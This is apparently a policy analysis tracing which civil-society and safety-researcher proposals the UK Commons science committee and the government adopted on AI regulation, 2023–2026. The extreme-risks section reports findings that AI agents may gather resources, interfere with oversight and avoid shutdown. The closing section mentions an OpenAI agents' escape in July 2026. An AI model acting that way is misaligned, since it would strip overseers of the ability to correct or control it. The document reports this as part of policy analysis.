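| Test | Recommendations | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: do protections reach every sector? | 1–5 | Rethink the data bill; review legal rights; explore an AI ombudsman; explain who will apply the principles where no regulator exists |
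| Capability: do regulators and others have the means to act? | 6–12 | Due regard duty; common powers for regulators; clearer liability; more funding, including for civil society |
| Urgency: will the government act soon enough? | 13–18 | Legislation on foundation models; compulsory reporting by their developers; a broad definition of safety at the AI summit |

Ada supported the due regard duty but thought it too weak alone, because a regulator could comply by telling the government that it had considered the principles. It wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament against fixed measures and to publish data showing whether the system reduced risks. An ombudsman would give people one place to complain, including in sectors where no formal route existed.

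The briefing also returned to the division of duties in Ada's submission, and said that large developers could use contracts to pass legal and financial risk to smaller companies further down the chain. In the hiring example, the employer might then pay for a fault in a model it had never been able to examine. Ada wanted clearer liability law so that the party best able to prevent a harm had a reason to do so. It thought this especially important for the UK, whose AI companies were stronger at building products on existing models than at developing models.

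On foundation models, Ada's views were closer to those of the safety researchers. Many regulators could act only when a product reached the market or its users, so Ada asked the government to explore powers over developers at an earlier stage. It argued that addressing present harms and possible existential risks would probably require the same institutions.

Ada remained critical of the government's approach in 2025 and 2026. Birtwistle said in October 2025 that the UK regulated AI "only incidentally and not well" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). Ada also warned that public services might adopt AI faster than the UK could evaluate or govern it (Horton, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, 2026).

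## Which points did the reports and the government take up?

The Committee cited about a quarter of the submissions in its interim report and fewer than a tenth in its final report. It recommended few of the proposals made by research institutes and rights groups. When government policy came to resemble one of these proposals, others had usually asked for the same thing.

### Which submissions the Committee cited

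In its interim report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited 26 of the 105 submissions. It cited six of the 18 from research institutes and rights groups: those from the Ada Lovelace Institute, Big Brother Watch, Connected by Data, Creative Commons, Liberty and the Public Law Project. It cited ten of the 25 from companies and trade bodies, and two of the four papers by researchers concerned with extreme risks, one by Belfield and his colleagues and the other by Whittlestone and Moulange.

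The Committee cited Creative Commons four times, more than any other contributor, and Ada three times. Liberty and Connected by Data each appear in only one footnote, as the source for one example of bias.

The Committee did not cite 79 of the submissions. These include both papers by Cohen and Osborne, and the submissions from David Leslie, Marion Oswald, BCS, Carnegie UK, the consumer group Which?, the Institute for the Future of Work and the Oxford Internet Institute.

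The Committee also quoted what some authors said at hearings. It quoted Osborne many times, Birtwistle four times and Cohen once, but never quoted Oswald, who appeared alongside Birtwistle. Birtwistle's answers mattered most in the chapter on the government's approach, where the Committee made its recommendations on regulators and legislation. The only written evidence it cited in that chapter came from Google, RELX, the cyber security firm NCC Group and ADS, a trade body.

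In its final report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited 10 of the 115 submissions. Five were from regulators and other public bodies, and none were from research institutes. The only civil society groups among the 10 were Creative Commons and the Internet Watch Foundation. The Committee cited Creative Commons once, for the point that developers depend on data. It cited none of the safety researchers' submissions, although its footnotes include a February 2024 paper on computing power that Belfield and Avin co-wrote.

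The Internet Watch Foundation reported that people were using AI tools, mostly open-source ones, to generate child sexual abuse imagery. The charity wanted more regulatory oversight of open-source models and their data sets before release. The Committee cited this proposal but did not recommend it. It asked the government only how it would give police and regulators enough resources to deal with illegal and harmful content.

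### Eight proposals

The table follows eight proposals through both reports and the government's responses. Entries dated February 2024 refer to *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's response to the white paper consultation, as the Committee described it.

| Proposal | Interim report, August 2023 | Final report, May 2024 | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research access to company data | Describes Ada's proposal; no recommendation | National bank of public data; no duty on companies | Promised researchers more public computing power |
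| Shared liability | Describes several views; no recommendation | Guidance on existing law; new law where appropriate | February 2024: would take expert advice |
| Limits on police facial recognition | Describes both sides; no recommendation | Independent testing of AI tools before use; no special rule for police | No commitment mentioned by the Committee |
| Explainability | Describes the disagreement; no recommendation | Accept that some models will stay unexplainable; test their outputs | February 2024: departments must record how they use algorithms |
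| Gap analysis | Recommended | Recommended again, with published results | Agreed in February 2024; unfinished in May 2024 |
| Central coordination | More may be necessary | Steering committee able to direct regulators | Central risk function, November 2023; steering committee, February 2024 |
| Statutory duties | AI bill in November 2023 | Legislate if the current approach proves insufficient | No bill before the 2024 election; law on the most powerful models promised in January 2025; still no bill in December 2026 |
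| Measures against extreme risks | Twelfth of twelve challenges; doubts about a pause | National security bodies to lead, with the AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute, November 2023; legal footing promised in January 2025 |

### Data, liability and the police

Most of the rights groups' evidence appears in the interim report's chapter on the twelve challenges. The Committee described these problems without trying to solve them, because it thought the best responses were not yet obvious, and asked the government to address all twelve. It made nine recommendations in the whole report, according to Wiggin's *Governance of AI Report*. None of them was for Ada's proposed law on access to data or for limits on police cameras.

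In its final report, the Committee offered answers to the challenges, calling them a "starter for ten". It suggested a national bank of anonymised public data, including NHS and BBC data, to help start-ups, and cited Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm, for the idea. Ada had wanted researchers to have access to large companies' data. The Committee did not propose this, and instead asked the competition regulator to act against abuses of market power.

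The Committee came closer to Ada on liability. It said that nobody who used AI to inflict harm should escape the consequences, "whether they are a developer, deployer, or intermediary", and Ada had named much the same parties. But DeepMind had also supported shared responsibility, and many respondents to the white paper consultation wanted the government to help allocate liability. The Committee's wording also fits deliberate misuse better than unintended faults, such as bias in hiring software.

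Neither report called for a specific limit on police use of facial recognition. In the final report, the Committee mentioned the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the Metropolitan Police's software as a step towards dealing with bias. Big Brother Watch had used the same tests as evidence that the software was biased.

The Committee recommended that organisations be required to have AI tools independently tested before using them. It also wanted developers and users to publish figures on bias, much as companies publish their pay gaps. A testing requirement would address Birtwistle's complaint that no law clearly obliged the police to test their cameras. The Committee did not credit him, and other bodies were also taking steps against bias. The medicines regulator, for example, had said that applicants seeking approval for new medical devices would have to explain how they dealt with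 bias.

### Accepting the black box

The Committee thought the black box challenge was perhaps the most far-reaching of the twelve. It concluded that some models would remain unexplainable, and asked regulators to prioritise testing the models' outputs while still trying to establish how the models had reached them. This was closer to the Birmingham medical group's view than to that of the Public Law Project, which had wanted AI to be easier to explain.

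The Committee cited neither group on this point in the final report. It relied on a House of Lords report about large language models and on an international scientific report prepared for the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the scientific report, even researchers could not explain in understandable terms how general-purpose models reached their decisions. The Birmingham group wrote about medical tools, so the similarity between its submission and the final report is weak evidence of influence.

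For decisions about individuals, in areas such as insurance or recruitment, the Committee also wanted trained people to review the AI tool's output and those affected to have a right to challenge the decision. This partly met Connected by Data's request for better redress. Connected by Data had also proposed that affected people should help to develop and govern AI, but the Committee did not take this up.

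The Committee also warned in its summary that a person overseeing a model may be "unequal to the power and complexity" of it, which is a reason to doubt the Committee's own remedy.

### From a bill to readiness for one

In August 2023 the Committee asked the government to include a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in that November's King's Speech, which would set out its plans for new laws. The Committee argued that this was the last chance before a general election, and that Parliament would otherwise be unlikely to pass a law until late 2025. By then the EU's AI Act might have become the standard in practice. Greg Clark, the Committee's chair, said in a statement carried by Wired-Gov that the government might need to act more urgently if its ambitions were to go "beyond talks".

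The idea of a law came largely from the government, which had said in the white paper that it expected to create the due regard duty. Ada supported the duty in its briefing of 18 July 2023, but the Committee agreed its report the following day.

The government replied on 16 November 2023 that it wanted to learn more about models and their risks "rather than rushing to legislate". At the hearing on 13 December, Clark pressed Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, on the duty. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she accepted that the government would eventually have to create it, but said that a one-clause bill on that alone would be "very peculiar". Computer Weekly reported that she also warned that acting before the government understood the technology could stifle innovation.

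Donelan's point about the one-clause bill was reasonable, because a duty to consider five broad principles would have done little about the most powerful models. But the Committee had proposed the duty as the minimum for the bill and allowed for other measures.

By May 2024 Parliament had no time left for a bill. The Committee asked the next government to "stand ready" to legislate if regulators, existing law and companies' voluntary commitments proved insufficient. It wanted ministers to say more about the criteria for legislating, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model, and then to report to Parliament every quarter on whether AI had met them.

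This request was weaker than the one in 2023 because it made legislation depend on signs that the existing approach was failing. Whittlestone and Moulange had suggested that the government might need rules before harm occurred. The condition could still have allowed for that if ministers had based it on what a model could do, without waiting for an accident.

### Regulators' powers and money

The gap analysis was the Committee's clearest success. In its interim report, the Committee asked the government to check whether regulators had the staff, money and legal powers to apply the white paper's principles. In February 2024 the government agreed to review gaps in regulators' powers and remits. Clark welcomed this in a statement that Wired-Gov published as *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step towards addressing AI governance*.

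Whittlestone and Moulange proposed in 2022 that institutions around the regulators should find and close gaps. The Committee did not cite them for the idea, and the government had already listed "gap analysis" among the central functions in the white paper. Birtwistle and others had also told MPs that regulators needed more capacity. The Committee's main contribution was to ask explicitly about new powers. When the Committee published its final report, the review was unfinished, and the Committee warned that there was no time to change regulators' powers before the election.

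The proposals on coordination are easier to trace to companies. techUK and RELX wanted more regulators to cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the regulators for competition, data protection, communications and financial conduct. The Committee cited both, and said that the government might need a stronger central function than it had planned. In its November 2023 reply, the government said it was setting up a central AI risk function, according to Bristows' *AI Governance Update*. Three months later, it promised a steering committee of officials and regulators. The Committee then asked for this steering committee to have the power to direct regulators where their responsibilities overlapped, while respecting their independence.

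The government also announced £10 million to help regulators prepare for AI. The Committee called this "clearly insufficient". Split equally among the 14 regulators that the government had asked to publish their plans for AI, it came to about £714,000 each. The Committee compared each regulator's share with Microsoft's annual UK turnover. The share was about 0.0085% of that turnover.

Birtwistle's figures from the May 2023 hearing are a more useful comparison, although they cover all of a regulator's work. The smallest budget he mentioned, £36 million a year for the rail and road regulator, is about 50 times as large as one share of the new money. He had asked for a clearer commitment, but on funding the Committee cited the head of Ofcom and the Committee on Standards in Public Life. The Committee recommended more public money and suggested a levy on industry.

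### Extreme risks

The Committee put the existential challenge last in its list of twelve. It did not say the list was in order of importance, but it was plainly sceptical, writing in the interim report that people should not see AI as creating machines "capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". Cohen's argument is about systems that act independently in pursuit of a reward.

The Committee also doubted that a pause in AI development was workable, and noted that leading companies sometimes seek regulation to protect themselves from new competitors. None of the three groups of safety researchers is on record as asking the inquiry for a pause. Cohen's proposal to restrict certain kinds of long-term planning agents appears in neither report.

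In the final report, the Committee agreed with the government that existential risks were "high impact but low probability". It wanted regulators to concentrate on present harms and the national security services to lead on existential risk, with support from the AI Safety Institute, the government's new body for testing advanced models. It also wanted governments to discuss the danger at international summits if it grew.

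The final report describes findings that AI agents may gather resources, interfere with oversight and avoid being switched off, because doing so helps them achieve their goals. This passage closely resembles what Cohen had told MPs, but the Committee took it from the scientific report for the Seoul summit and did not mention Cohen.

The government acted on extreme risks before the Committee reported. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. Some of the money was for using AI in public services, but the total was ten times what regulators later received. The Committee wanted the government to invite as many countries as possible to the Bletchley Park summit, and ministers confirmed soon afterwards that they had invited China. It also wanted the twelve challenges to form the basis of the discussions, but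 the government focused the summit on the safety of frontier AI.

The Committee was firmer about access to new models, asking the government to name any company that had refused the AI Safety Institute access before release and to give the company's reasons. Leading developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to work with governments on testing models before release, but *Politico* reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the institute such access.

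### The promised law

The Labour government elected in July 2024 replied to the final report on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report came out. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), the government agreed with the Committee that AI-specific legislation was required and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. The government promised more than the final report had requested, since the Committee had asked only for readiness to legislate.

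Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* noted that the government also planned to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing and to leave the use of AI in particular fields to existing regulators. A law on the most powerful models would have partly provided the cross-cutting rules that Whittlestone and Moulange had raised. It would have done little about facial recognition or hiring software, which do not need such models.

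Three days later the government published its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), a plan for expanding the use of AI. In the plan's foreword, the Prime Minister called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". In June 2025 Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which loosened the limits on automated decisions. Connected by Data had criticised an earlier bill for doing the same.

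Britain still had no AI bill in December 2026. A parliamentary committee had called for one in September, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

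Burnham also warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, a possibility the Committee had dismissed in August 2023. His plans follow a different order from the Committee's. In 2023 the Committee wanted a British law quickly so that the UK could lead abroad, and in 2024 it doubted that a global system of AI governance was realistic or desirable. Burnham's approach is closer to that of Cohen and Osborne, who thought rival countries would cooperate once they understood the danger.

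The Committee's 2024 test for legislation was whether voluntary commitments and existing law were enough, and that question has become more pressing. After the OpenAI agents' escape in July 2026, Chi Onwurah, the Committee's current chair, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were enough. Ministers could answer more clearly if they had a published trigger for legislation, as the Committee requested.
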